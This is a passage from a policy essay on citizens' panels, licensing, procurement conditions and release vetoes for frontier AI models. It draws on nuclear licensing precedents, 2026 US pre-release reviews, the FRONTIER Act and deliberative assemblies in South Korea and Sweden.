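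- Military and foreign affairs. Section 553 doesn't apply to these functions, and an agency could argue that frontier AI involves both.
- Contracts and grants. The section doesn't apply to these either, although federal purchasing law has some comment requirements of its own.
- Guidance. An agency can publish its interpretation of a law or a general statement of policy without taking comments. Guidance isn't supposed to bind anyone, but a company that depends on the agency's goodwill may well follow it.

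Congress can also exempt a whole programme, though the Congressional Research Service (2016) notes that it must do so expressly. It did this for export controls in the U.S. Code's *Administrative procedure*, which exempts the Commerce Department's export rules from notice-and-comment and from ordinary court review. The President need only notify two congressional committees before amending the rules. A developer or a campaign group could still bring a constitutional claim, but neither could rely on the argument that won in *Ohio*.

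The department used this freedom in January 2025, when it published an interim final rule restricting exports of advanced chips and of the most capable closed models' weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. It invited comments for 120 days, but two days before they were due, the new administration announced that it would rescind the rule. A citizens' panel could have submitted a report, but no law would have required anyone to answer it. The government can also avoid making a rule at all, as it has with its unpublished framework for reviewing new models.

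### Should Congress exempt model licensing?

Mark and Scher want Congress to create another exemption, for a licensing system in which developers would need government approval to release dangerous models. They think ordinary rulemaking is too slow for this system, so they would exempt it from public comment, White House review and the paperwork law. Under the paperwork law, for instance, the agency would need fresh approval whenever new safety requirements called for new information from developers.

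The worry about speed is reasonable. An agency that took a year to update its tests might be testing for the dangers of models that nobody uses any more. But the comment period usually takes only 30 to 60 days, while the two White House reviews can take 180 and the paperwork 268. Congress could remove the two longer delays and keep the comments. The agency would still need time to read the comments and write its answers. California's agency took five months from the end of its first comment period to the final vote, including the second round.

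Without the comment process, the agency would no longer have to publish a draft or answer objections to it, so it could ignore a citizens' panel's report. Courts could still strike down an arbitrary rule unless Congress also exempted it from review, but challengers would have less evidence of what the agency had overlooked. Developers would lose much less than the public, because the agency would still consult them regularly for the test results and technical advice it needed to write its criteria.

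Congress could instead let the agency issue urgent criteria as an interim rule that expires after, say, six months. To keep the criteria in force, the agency would have to take comments, submit the rule to a permanent panel and answer the panel's recommendations before the deadline. Developers would have a reason to delay the process until the rule lapsed, so the law should let the agency renew it once if the agency didn't cause the delay.

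## Conditions attached to licences and government contracts

Licence conditions are easier to enforce than ordinary rules, which usually require an agency to catch the companies that break them. A company must show that it meets the conditions before it can act, and it can lose the licence if it breaks them later. A government contract can also carry conditions, but a company that refuses them loses only the government's business. In both cases, a citizens' panel could help write the conditions, and officials who already have the power to refuse a licence or contract could enforce them.

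### How a licence binds a developer

A law could require a licence for every release of a frontier model. The developer would apply to an agency with its test results, and the agency could refuse the licence, grant it, or grant it with conditions. For example, it might allow only vetted security firms to use the model for the first 60 days. If the developer opened the model to everyone on day 20, the agency could suspend the licence without proof that the early release had hurt anyone, and any further sale would be illegal.

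Which step needs the licence matters a great deal. American electricity companies used to need one permit to build a nuclear power station and another to run it. By the time they applied for the second, they had spent billions of dollars, so a refusal would have been very costly. The regulator later let them apply for both before they started building. The training run is AI's closest equivalent to building the plant, so a licence that covered only release would create the same problem, because the developer would already have paid for training.

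The agency could include public deliberation when it decides how much risk is acceptable, considers an application, and reviews a licence.

Nuclear safety goals show why the acceptable level of risk is a good question for a panel. In 1986 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission set a goal that, for people living near a reactor, the risk of dying soon after a reactor accident should be at most 0.1% of the risk of dying in all other accidents. About 5 Americans in 10,000 died in accidents each year, so the goal came to 5 in 10 million a year. Engineers can estimate whether a reactor meets the goal, but they can't calculate whether 0.1% is the right limit. The commission chose that figure after public workshops and comments. A panel could likewise choose an acceptable level of risk for AI-assisted cyberattacks, and the agency would then have to turn it into tests.

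Periodic review would also supply a regular trigger, because a developer whose licence expires after a year has to apply again to keep selling its model. (American reactor licences last up to 40 years, which would be absurd for AI.)

### What the public gets from nuclear hearings

The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 obliges the NRC to hold a hearing on a licence if anyone "whose interest may be affected" asks for one. Under the procedure that the commission has long used, this right comes with several hurdles:

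- Opponents usually have 60 days from the public notice to file a petition.
- They must show a personal stake. For a reactor, living within about 50 miles is normally enough.
- They must point to a specific fault in the application and support it with facts or an expert's opinion. A general fear of radiation won't do, but an evacuation plan that relies on a closed bridge might.
- A board of three, usually a lawyer and two scientists or engineers, hears the evidence and decides. The loser can appeal to the commissioners and then to a federal court.

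Opponents can often see confidential documents if they promise to keep them secret. They pay for their own lawyers and experts, because Congress has forbidden the commission to fund them.

A contested licensing case can take years. In 1997 a group of electricity companies applied to store spent nuclear fuel on a Native American reservation in Utah. The hearings covered, among other things, the chance that a fighter jet would crash into the site. The companies got their licence in 2006 but never built the facility. A 20-year licence renewal for the Pilgrim nuclear plant in Massachusetts took more than six years. Both cases were long even for nuclear licensing because their opponents were unusually determined.

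Opponents have seldom stopped a project at a hearing, and their few victories were unusual. In 1984 a board refused to let the Byron plant in Illinois operate because it doubted the quality of the construction, but it approved the plant nine months later after more inspections. In 1997 another board refused a licence for a uranium plant between two Black communities in Louisiana because officials hadn't properly investigated whether racial discrimination had influenced the choice of site. The commission overturned part of that decision, but the company had already spent seven years on its application and gave up. A proposed reactor in Maryland failed in 2012 because its owner was French and the law didn't allow foreign ownership.

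The law has also required a hearing before construction even when nobody objects. Between 2012 and 2018 the commission licensed new reactors at eight sites after such hearings, and it rejected no application that reached one.

Counting refusals understates the effect of the right to a hearing. From 2007, New York State and the environmental group Riverkeeper contested the renewal of the licences for Indian Point, a nuclear plant near New York City. The plant kept running on its old licences during the case. In 2017 the owner agreed to close it by 2021, and the opponents dropped their case. The owner also blamed low electricity prices, so the hearing wasn't the only cause, but without it the state would have had much less to bargain with.

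An AI agency couldn't copy this system unchanged, because a model that people use everywhere has no equivalent of the 50-mile zone. Congress would have to define who has a stake. It could make a permanent panel a party to every case and give it a budget for a lawyer and a technical expert, who would read the confidential test results and argue for the limits the panel had set. That way, the members wouldn't each have to master a 300-page safety report.

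The other difficulty is that hearings are slow. At the Vogtle plant in Georgia, officials finished their safety review in August 2011, but the company didn't get its licence until the following February, even though the hearing had no opponents. Frontier developers release new models every few weeks or months, so a hearing on each one would take too long. A yearly hearing on the developer's licence seems feasible. Between hearings, the agency could tighten the conditions at once and hear the developer's objections afterwards, but it would have to hear the panel before loosening them. A rough precedent is a 1983 law that lets the NRC amend a reactor's licence before holding a hearing if the change poses no significant hazard.

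### How the US government began reviewing models in 2026

President Trump signed an executive order on frontier AI on 2 June 2026. An earlier draft had proposed 90 days of mandatory testing, but The Next Web reports that the White House scrapped it in May. The final order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), gave officials 60 days to create a classified test of models' hacking abilities, with the director of the National Security Agency deciding which models count as "covered frontier models". Within the same period, officials had to design a voluntary framework through which developers could give the government access to such a model up to 30 days before other trusted partners. Under the order's terms, nothing in this part authorised a mandatory licence, and nobody could use the order to enforce a right against the government in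 court.

Ten days later the Commerce Department used export controls to bar Anthropic from giving any foreign national access to its two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Fortune (2026) reported that the ban covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. Anthropic shut both models off for everyone. The *Complaint* (2026) by Protect Democracy, a non-profit that later sued the government, states that the company had ninety minutes to comply and that officials had never used this power to control access to an AI model before.

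The government first let a few unnamed "trusted partners" use Mythos 5 again. *Fable’s Return and Fallout* reports that it lifted the controls on 30 June and that customers regained access to Fable 5 on 1 July.

OpenAI was about to launch GPT-5.6 while Anthropic's models were still offline. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* quotes OpenAI's 26 June announcement that it would start with a small group of partners because the government had asked it to. The administration approved a broad launch on 8 July. Because officials had only made a request this time, there was no order to challenge.

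The voluntary framework was ready by the start of August. Semafor's *White House's AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* (2026) reported that officials told a handful of companies about it on 4 August and said they wouldn't publish it. The companies at the meeting agreed to the arrangement, according to Fortune. Axios' *Scoop* (2026), citing people briefed on the text, reported that it covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but doesn't clearly define "state-of-the-art". Some in the industry worried that companies left out of the briefing wouldn't join a scheme they hadn't read. In The Daily Signal's *SCOOP* (2026), Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a think tank, accepted that there might be good reasons for keeping the test secret but saw none for hiding how the programme works. In September Semafor reported that more than two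 dozen groups from the left and the right had asked for the framework to be published.

On 7 August, Protect Democracy requested the framework under the Freedom of Information Act and asked who was taking part and what law the government was relying on. It sued on 1 September. The two sides reached an agreement that month, but The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that the administration then declined to produce the key documents. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) describes a letter of 30 October in which the administration withheld all 60 pages that officials had found, including the seven-page framework and 28 messages to AI labs identifying trusted partners.

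The government's reasons for withholding the documents include national security and commercial confidentiality. The national security reason is hard to reconcile with a White House official's statement to reporters in August that being unclassified didn't mean the administration would "broadcast" the framework to everyone. In early November, Bot Mutiny found no court ruling on the dispute. If Protect Democracy wins, it will get the documents, but the public still won't have a right to comment on the framework or to be heard before the government uses it.

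### A binding review without a public role

The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, calls the result a licensing system that is "voluntary" in name only. The administration can answer that its order expressly rules out a licence and that no law requires developers to wait for approval. But a developer that has seen a competitor lose its two best products in ninety minutes will probably wait when officials ask. So in practice the United States now has something close to a release licence, without the published conditions or the hearing that normally come with one.

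The public has no part at any of the three points. The NSA's director uses a secret test to decide which models are dangerous enough to cover. Nobody outside the government and the companies can ask for a hearing on a particular model. If the framework provides for a periodic review, the public can't read about it. Anthropic could negotiate, and got its models back in under three weeks, but a hospital whose software ran on Fable 5 had nobody to negotiate with. The June controls also didn't need public comments first, because Congress has exempted export controls from that procedure.

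A citizens' panel could help choose the trusted partners without seeing the secret test. The June order mentions rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities among those that might need powerful models for defence, and somebody has to decide whether they get access before the large banks and software companies. The Center for American Progress worries that an administration could secretly give one political party early access before an election. A panel could publish an order of priority, which officials would have to follow or explain why they hadn't. The panel could also say how long the public should wait for a useful model while defenders patch their systems.

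### What new laws would add

Anthropic wants Congress to replace the improvised system with a legal one. *Policy on the AI Exponential*, by its chief executive, Amodei, compares frontier models to airliners. Outside testers would check each powerful model for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that speeds up the other three. The government could block a model that failed or take it off the market.

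Anthropic (2026) describes several ways to limit that power. Under one option, the agency could not act on its own view of the risk. It could act only if required reports were missing, if the outside evaluator was unqualified or had too little time or access, or if the developer or the evaluator had itself found a "significant" risk of catastrophe. This guards against political favouritism, but it leaves the most important judgement to private organisations. The public would get risk reports at least every six months, along with the evaluator's review of them. Civil society groups could give input when the agency reviewed which developers the law should cover. The proposal includes no public hearing, though a panel could easily be asked what "significant" should mean.

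The FRONTIER Act, which the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan introduced in the House of Representatives in July 2026, would require audits and outside verification, and would license the verifiers rather than the models. According to the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), the verification requirement would apply to developers with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years. Each would have to hire a verifier to assess whether it keeps risk at an acceptable level, which the bill defines as one where a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk.

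That definition doesn't settle how to weigh a small chance of catastrophe against steady benefits. Suppose a verifier estimates that a model has a one in 10,000 chance each year of helping someone to kill 50,000 people, and that it saves 100 lives a year by improving medical care. The expected toll is 50,000 ÷ 10,000 = 5 deaths a year, so the model passes easily on a simple count of lives. Many people would still reject it, because they give a massacre more weight than its expected toll or because the victims wouldn't be the patients who benefited, and a verifier has no special authority to decide this for them.

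The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would give the public some say by putting every regulation through notice-and-comment, including the minimum standards for safety frameworks and the criteria for licensing verifiers. The bill also provides for expert panels to advise on those licences, and Congress could add a citizens' panel to advise on acceptable risk. Developers would have to publish their audits with sensitive parts removed.

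The bill's emergency powers are stronger but give the public less of a role. The commerce secretary could suspend a model's development, release or internal use for 45 days on a preliminary finding of imminent catastrophe, and for 90 days on a full one. The developer could demand a quick hearing and then go to court. The Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan mentions no hearing for anyone else. Companies would still be much better off than in June 2026, because the secretary would have to give reasons and the order would expire. The bill would also make this the only way federal officials could restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* listed the bill as pending in a House committee.

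The European Commission already has such powers. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to enforce the AI Act's duties on general-purpose models. It can demand documents, test a model, and require the developer to reduce a serious risk, restrict the model's availability or withdraw it. It can also fine the developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Developers don't need the Commission's approval before releasing a model, so this is not a licensing system.

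The AI Act lets some outsiders prompt an investigation. Companies that build products on a model can file a formal complaint about its developer, and a panel of independent scientists can alert the Commission to a risk. Ordinary people can complain to a national authority about an AI system they think breaks the law, but they can't make the Commission examine the model behind it. The developer, by contrast, has a right to be heard before the Commission fines it.

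| System | Power to stop a model | What the public can do |
|---|---|---|
| US review in 2026 | Export controls, or a request that is hard to refuse | Ask for documents |
| Anthropic's proposal | Fines and bans after listed violations | Read risk reports and evaluators' reviews |
| FRONTIER Act | Emergency orders of 45 or 90 days | Comment on rules and read edited audits |
| EU AI Act | Restriction or withdrawal, plus fines | Complain to a national authority |

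None of these four gives a citizens' panel a role, and only the FRONTIER Act would require officials to respond to public comments. Adding a panel to any of them would be fairly easy, since each needs somebody to decide how much risk is too much.

### Frazier's council, step by step

A government can also set conditions as a customer. The council of 100 Americans that Frazier, a legal scholar at the University of Texas, proposes is the most developed plan for giving the public control of those conditions. He calls it the People's AI Constitution Council, and it would work like this:

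1. A random draw produces the members, who serve for two years.
2. Before their term starts, they spend three months learning the basics of AI and the latest thinking on model constitutions.
3. AI labs, non-profits and university programmes submit constitutions. Members of the public can submit one too, if they collect 100,000 electronic signatures.
4. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) checks the submissions for gaps and undue risks.
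5. The council chooses three of them. It doesn't write its own.
6. Federal contracts require models trained on one of the three.
7. Two years later, a new council keeps, amends or replaces them.

The plan avoids several weaknesses of company consultations. The council meets on a schedule that no developer controls, it answers a clear question, and a purchasing official can apply its answer. Choosing among finished texts is also much easier for 100 people than drafting one.

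Who submits the texts matters at least as much as who chooses among them. If OpenAI, Anthropic and Google each enter their own constitution and the council picks those three, no developer has to change anything, and the companies would presumably advertise the council's approval. Requiring at least one of the three texts to come from outside the industry would help. But somebody would then have to train a capable model on that text so that CAISI could report on the model's behaviour, and only a few companies could do this well.

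The condition would also be hard to check. Two developers could train on the same document and end up with quite different models, because the text is only one influence on behaviour. Frazier argues elsewhere in his essay that lawmakers should regulate outcomes more than the details of models. His council would be stronger if it followed that advice and also chose some tests, such as one with a limit on how often a model may deceive a user. An agency could then fail a model without arguing over how the company had trained it.

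Contract law offers better enforcement than most of the arrangements discussed so far. An agency can cancel the contract. If a company falsely certifies that it meets the terms, the False Claims Act lets a whistleblower sue on the government's behalf and keep up to 30% of the money recovered, so an engineer who knew that the company had not used the constitution would have a strong reason to report it. Members of the council would not gain the right to sue merely by having chosen the text.

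The US federal government already sets conditions on the values of the models it buys. A July 2025 executive order requires agencies to buy only language models that are "truth-seeking" and ideologically neutral, and to charge a company the cost of removing its model if the company breaks those terms. The arrangements Frazier's plan needs therefore largely exist, but the president sets the conditions instead of a council. A later president could set up the council in much the same way, because contract terms are generally exempt from notice-and-comment rulemaking. A successor could then abolish it, unless Congress had established it by statute.

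### Would developers opt out?

Frazier thinks it likely that few labs would give up such a "lucrative business line". Recent prices suggest that the business isn't always lucrative. In 2025 leading AI companies offered their chatbots to federal agencies for a dollar or less, a practice that Tech Policy Press criticised as a way of deepening the industry's hold on government. A company charging so little would lose almost no revenue from those sales if it gave them up, but it would also lose whatever else it hoped to gain from the agencies, such as future sales or influence.

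The only real test came in February 2026, when Anthropic refused the military's terms knowing that it might lose its defence contract. The contract was worth at most $200 million and the company's revenue was running at about $14 billion a year, so it could afford to refuse. The dispute was about how a customer could use the model, not the values built into it, but it shows that a frontier developer will sometimes give up government work over a principle.

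The punishment went far beyond the contract, as President Trump banned Anthropic's products across the government in addition to the defence department's supply-chain designation. In August a federal judge, Rita Lin, ruled that these broad measures were illegal, according to FedScoop's *Trump administration attempts to punish, ban Anthropic were unlawful, judge rules* (2026). She found that the government had retaliated against the company for its speech, denied it proper notice and failed to follow its own procedures, but said that the department was free to choose its own supplier. Unless a higher court disagrees, a developer that rejected the council's constitutions could therefore lose its contracts but not much else, which makes refusing safer than it looked in the spring.

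The government may also find the condition hard to keep. According to FedScoop, reports suggest that it was using Mythos while its lawyers defended the supply-chain label in court. If the best model for defending power stations followed none of the three constitutions, agencies would ask for an exception and probably get it. A statute could limit each exception to a few months and require the agency to explain it to the council in public.

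I would expect most developers to accept the condition all the same, because accepting it could be cheap.

Frazier's plan leaves AI developers free to sell models trained to other standards, so a company could build one version for federal agencies and leave its public version unchanged. Anthropic already reserves the freedom to train its military models to different standards. If companies built separate versions for the government, nearly every lab might sign up, but the council would still have no say over the chatbots most people use.

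Frazier hopes the standard would spread because large firms and non-profits would prefer models that meet it. That could happen with banks or hospitals, which like to point to an official standard when something goes wrong. It is less likely with consumers, who mostly choose a chatbot because it is useful or free. The government could demand that a supplier train all its models on an approved constitution, but this would invite a free-speech challenge. McMullan and Frazier (2026), in *Who Writes the AI Constitution?*, warn that regulating the contents of these documents raises First Amendment problems.

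States could try the idea first. Frazier and Reddie (2026), in *The Government Is Choosing AI Models. Who Chooses Their Values?*, argue that the public deserves a say over the values of the AI that governments buy, and they give state and local examples. California has an AI assistant called Poppy for its employees, North Dakota's legislative staff use AI to help summarise bills, and the Los Angeles Superior Court is working with an AI company on case management. The FRONTIER Act would override some state laws on frontier safety but leave states' purchasing rules alone. California could therefore ask 100 residents to choose the constitution for Poppy's next contract, whether or not Congress passes the bill.

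## Vetoes over the release of a model

A company can turn down a government contract if it dislikes the terms, but it would have to obey a law that lets a citizens' panel stop a model's release. OpenAI's safety committee already has this sort of power over that company's models, but nobody appears to have given it to ordinary people. The closest precedents come from energy, where a South Korean panel decided whether two partly built reactors would be finished, and Swedish municipalities have the right to refuse nuclear plants and wind farms.

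### The parts of a veto

Suppose a law contained this clause:

> A developer must notify the citizens' panel before it releases a model that an outside evaluator has rated high-risk, and must then wait 30 days. If a majority of the panel's members object within that time, the developer may not release the model for six months. The government may lift the ban for national security reasons.

It has six parts, and a developer could exploit a badly drafted version of nearly any of them:

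- The trigger is the evaluator's rating. If the developer picks the evaluator, it has some influence over whether the panel ever hears about a model.
- The holder is the panel, whose members somebody has to draw, brief and pay.
- While the panel considers the model, the developer may not release it, though it may go on using it internally.
- The required majority is more than half of all members, so a member who stays at home in effect votes for release.
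- The ban lasts six months. The clause leaves open whether the developer can retrain the model slightly, call it a new one and start again.
- The government can override the panel, and "national security" is vague enough to cover almost any model worth worrying about.

Under the clause, the evaluator makes the technical diagnosis and the panel judges the risk. *What an AI citizens assembly should and should not decide* supports this split, partly because giving an assembly the technical details could be dangerous.

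### Why the default matters most

Under this clause, the model comes out on day 31 if the panel can't agree or runs out of time. If the law instead barred the developer from releasing the model until a majority consented, a divided or late panel would keep it off the market.

The default also changes how the developer behaves. A developer that needs the panel's approval has a strong reason to explain the model clearly and quickly, because confused members may well vote no. If the panel's silence counts as approval, the developer can send it 4,000 pages on the first day and wait until the twenty-ninth to answer questions.

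If a high-risk model can't be released without the panel's consent, anyone who can stop the panel from voting can block the release. An opponent could try to stop a vote by suing over how the organisers chose the members by lot. A government that let the panel's funding lapse would ban new high-risk models without having decided to.

European Union merger law uses a compromise. Companies planning a large merger must wait for the European Commission's approval, but the merger counts as approved if the Commission misses its deadline. The Commission can stop the clock when the companies are late with information. A panel with the same power would be less likely to miss its deadline because of those 4,000 pages.

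### South Korea's panel on Shin-Gori 5 and 6

Moon Jae-in won South Korea's presidency in May 2017 after promising to halt construction of two reactors, Shin-Gori 5 and 6, near the port of Busan. By then the work was 29.5% complete and 1.6 trillion won ($1.4 billion) had been spent, according to Nuclear Engineering International, a trade magazine. Moon asked a citizens' panel whether to finish the reactors and, as Aju Business Daily reported, promised to respect its recommendation.

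Korea Hydro & Nuclear Power, the state-controlled company building the reactors, agreed in July to suspend construction for three months. According to World Nuclear News' *Citizens recommend completion of Korean units*, the company expected to spend about 100 billion won ($88 million) looking after the equipment and the site during the pause. This estimate was about 6% of what the project had already cost.

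The Diplomat's *South Korea's Nuclear Energy Debate* (2017) describes how the commission in charge telephoned about 20,000 people and chose 500 at random to mirror the population. Participedia, an online database of public participation, records that 478 came to the orientation on 16 September and 471 voted at the end. They received a 70-page sourcebook with four chapters. The commission wrote one chapter on the process and one on nuclear power in general, and the two campaigns wrote one each. Members heard rival experts and talked in small groups, and in October they spent three days together before the final survey.

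The result was 59.5% for finishing the reactors and 40.5% against. (The Diplomat gives the first figure as 59.2%, but the other reports give 59.5%.) In the telephone survey, about 37% had wanted to finish them and 28% to stop, with the rest undecided. The commission had said beforehand that it would recommend the majority's view outright only if the gap exceeded the margin of error, and the 19-point gap was well above it.

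Moon gave way, and construction resumed. World Nuclear News' *South Korean president accepts public decision* quotes him asking supporters of his election pledge to "respect and accept" the recommendation. He kept his wider plan to phase out nuclear power, which the panel partly supported, since 53% of members also favoured relying on it less. Some nuclear researchers later attributed that second answer to timing, because members had just heard the closing presentation of the campaign against the reactors.

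The panel's decision was legally only advice, since nobody could have sued President Moon for ignoring it. It still worked much like a veto, because construction had already stopped, the question was a plain yes or no, and the whole country knew when the answer was due. President Macron's promise to the French climate convention covered 149 proposals, which ministries could weaken one at a time, but the public would easily have noticed if Moon's government had only partly followed a decision on whether to finish a reactor.

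It is good evidence that a leader will follow a panel against his own stated wishes. It is weaker evidence that he would do so at great expense, because cancelling would have wasted most of that 1,600 billion won, and Moon may have welcomed a respectable reason not to cancel. The state also controlled the company that had to stop work, whereas no government controls OpenAI or Anthropic. With a private developer, the pause itself would need a legal basis.

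### Sweden's municipal vetoes

Swedish law gives municipalities a veto over large nuclear facilities. Under the long-standing rules of the Environmental Code, the national government may allow such a facility only if the municipality's elected council has approved it. The council can refuse without showing that the facility is unsafe.

The government can override a municipality's refusal only for certain kinds of facility, including stores for nuclear waste, and only if the project is of the utmost importance to the nation. Even then, it can't override the refusal if another municipality has a suitable site and would probably accept the project, or if some other site would be better. The exception doesn't cover reactors, so a council's refusal of one is final.

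No government appears to have used the override for nuclear waste. The industry's waste company instead looked for a municipality willing to host the store. It dropped two northern municipalities in the 1990s after their residents voted no, and settled on Östhammar, which already had a nuclear power station. Östhammar's council approved the store in 2020, and the government did so in 2022. The municipality had years to study the plans and could pay for its own experts from a fund financed by the nuclear industry. A citizens' panel with a veto over a frontier developer's release would need similar funding.

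A simpler rule has applied to wind farms since 2009. The permit authority can't approve one without the municipality's consent, and the ordinary permit process has no override. Councils have used this power heavily. By the consultancy Westander's count, vetoes stopped roughly three quarters of the turbines that came up for decision in 2021. Some councils changed their minds after the company had spent years on environmental studies.

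Local incentives probably explain much of the difference. Östhammar could expect jobs from the waste store, while a wind farm's neighbours have to hear and see the turbines, and most of the electricity goes elsewhere. Members of a national panel on AI would have more balanced incentives, because they would share both the model's benefits and its dangers, but they would have less reason to care about harm it might do abroad.

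### How large a panel, and how large a majority

A panel chosen by lot can, by chance, disagree with the public it represents. How often this happens depends on the panel's size and the majority it needs.

Suppose 55% of the public would object to a model if everyone could deliberate on it. That figure is plausible. *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast* (Hendrix, 2026) reports that in five American polls this year, between 55% and 77% of respondents said AI is moving too fast or should slow down, although they hadn't deliberated and weren't judging a particular model.

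A panel of 100 people drawn at random from that public will include 55 objectors on average. The standard deviation, which measures how far the number typically strays from its average, is √(100 × 0.55 × 0.45), or about 5. A majority requires 51 objectors, which is just under one standard deviation below the average, so the chance that a majority objects is about 82%. With 500 people, the average is 275 and the standard deviation about 11. The 251 objectors needed are more than two standard deviations below the average, and the chance of a majority rises to about 99%. With a panel of 40, the size of the Swiss one, the chance is only 68%.

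The table shows how likely a panel from such a public is to block the release, depending on the majority required and whether the panel must vote to stop the release or to allow it.

| Majority required | 100 members, vote to stop | 500 members, vote to stop | 100 members, vote to allow | 500 members, vote to allow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than half | 82% | 99% | 87% | 99% |
| 60% | 18% | 1% | 99.8% | Over 99.9% |
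| Two thirds | 1% | Under 0.1% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |

The default, meaning what happens to the model if the vote fails, hardly matters under a simple majority, apart from ties, but largely decides the outcome under a two-thirds majority. The same 100 people with the same opinions would block the model once in a hundred times if two-thirds had to vote to stop it, and practically always if two-thirds had to vote to allow it. A legislator who proposed "a two-thirds vote of the panel" would therefore settle very little without specifying whether the vote was to stop the release or to allow it.

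One argument for requiring a high threshold to stop a release is that it reserves the veto for models that alarm most people. If 75% of the public objected to a release, a randomly selected panel of 100 would reach a two-thirds vote against it about 97% of the time. Where the public is nearly evenly split, there is less reason to let a random sample overrule a company.

These figures assume that members decide independently, but people who spend days in the same small group don't do so entirely. If opinions within each group of ten had a correlation of just 0.1, a majority of the panel of 100 would object about 74% of the time instead of 82%.

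The size of the panel also affects how long a veto should last. Suppose that 55% of the public objects to a release, and that the developer needs a majority's consent but may try again each month with a new panel of 100. Each panel has about a 13% chance of consenting, so after five attempts the developer is slightly more likely than not to have permission. With panels of 500, the chance over five attempts is only about 5%. A small panel's refusal should therefore stand until the developer has changed the model in a way that an evaluator can confirm.

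### The cost of waiting

Delay would cost developers more than it cost the Korean builders. If a new model would add $3 billion a year to a company's sales, a 30-day wait would cost it about $250 million in sales, nearly three times the forecast cost of the Shin-Gori delay. Customers would also go without the model during the wait, which matters more if it is good at finding security flaws or diagnosing disease.

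Much of the delay in Korea came from setting up the panel. The commission began work on 24 July and reported on 20 October, 88 days later, but the citizens didn't meet until day 54. A permanent panel could skip most of this setup. It could also meet while government testers examine the model. In the United States, officials may already have up to 30 days for this testing before other partners get access. A panel that finished in the same 30 days would delay the release only if it vetoed it.

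That timetable works only if the panel hears few cases a year, which is another reason to base the trigger on test results. *Coordinated Pausing*, a 2023 paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI, cites a survey in which 93% of 51 experts thought that labs should pause development if they detect sufficiently dangerous capabilities. A panel that met only after tests found such capabilities would not review routine releases.

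### Rivals, and a witness to a shared slowdown

A veto in one country doesn't hold back developers in another. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports a growing consensus among the people building AI that a slowdown may be necessary but that no lab can risk stopping alone. Tang (2026) accepts the point in *There is still time to reset the AI Doomsday Clock* and concludes that the labs need shared rules.

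The objection that foreign competitors would benefit is weaker against a veto over release than against a general slowdown. A lab that has to hold back a model for a month loses sales, but its researchers keep working and can still use the model. The objection is still serious, because a panel that refused one model after another would eventually leave the market to foreign companies.

Landemore and Tang think the race resembles a stag hunt but is usually mistaken for a prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does best by defecting, whatever the others do. In the stag hunt, which comes from a story of Rousseau's, several hunters can catch a stag if they all stay at their posts, but any one of them can leave to catch a hare, and then the stag escapes. They all prefer the stag, so a hunter goes after the hare only when he stops trusting the others.

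Suppose a shared slowdown is worth 4 to a lab, racing while its rival holds back is worth 3, racing against a rival that also races is worth 2, and holding back alone is worth nothing. If the lab thinks its rival will hold back with probability *p*, holding back has an expected value of 4*p* and racing has an expected value of 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*). Holding back is better when *p* is above two thirds. With four rivals, each independently 90% likely to hold back, the chance that all four do is 0.9⁴, or about 66%, just below the threshold. If the lab trusted its rivals slightly more, holding back would be the better choice. But if racing while the others held back were worth 5 instead of 3, the lab would race however much it trusted them.

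To create that trust, Landemore and Tang want verification and a witness whom every side believes. The outside evaluators whom Anthropic and OpenAI have pledged to let in could do the verification, but evaluators whom the labs engage won't reassure a competitor, let alone a rival government. The witness would be a citizens' assembly that represents the diversity of humanity and is independent of both the labs and national governments. Landemore, Sorota and Tang had already argued for sortition in governing AI in *Why picking citizens at random could be the best way to govern* (2023).

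Landemore and Tang propose "not coercion but an assurance mechanism". The assembly would report on what the labs were doing, and each lab would hold back because it believed the assembly's account of the others, not because the assembly could punish it. So this isn't a veto, and in law it would bind a developer no more than advice does. It could still matter a great deal, since a report that one lab had broken ranks would free all the others to stop holding back. According to the essay's title, the people will "set the pace", but an assembly with this role could only report whether the labs were keeping to a pace. Somebody would still have to choose that pace and decide what happens to a lab that exceeds it.

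The plan depends on governments and labs valuing a shared slowdown above a lead, and some of them may not. Hendrix quotes President Trump telling reporters in September that "whoever wins AI, wins", which suggests that he values the lead more. The lab heads sound more willing. Stokel-Walker (2026) notes in *Can the United Nations Help Slow the AI Race?* that Altman, Musk and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis have all backed Amodei's call to pace the frontier, but have not helped with the details.

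It is also unclear why Washington would believe an assembly with Chinese members, since their government could punish them for an answer it disliked. Citizens can't inspect a data centre themselves, so the assembly would have to rely on evaluators, and Beijing would have no clear reason to trust it if they were American. In a separate essay in August, Landemore named the United Nations as the natural convener of a global assembly, which might make Beijing more willing to trust it but would probably make Washington less willing.

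Tang's favourite precedent, the Montreal Protocol, had more force behind it. This 1987 treaty to protect the ozone layer set dates for ending the use of certain refrigerants, and Tang observes that investors made managers switch only once there was a deadline. The treaty also restricted trade with countries that stayed outside it. National vetoes could supply some of the same force. A country could legislate that its panel's veto applies only while the assembly reports that the main foreign developers are holding back too. No country would then have to go first, and the assembly's report would have a legal effect that its authors have not claimed for it.

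### Pressure on the members

If a month's delay costs a developer $250 million, it has a strong motive to influence the people who can impose that delay. When 55 members of a 100-person panel object to a release, the developer can defeat a vote to stop it by changing five minds. With the same share of objectors on a panel of 500, it would have to change 25, which is harder to arrange and much harder to hide.

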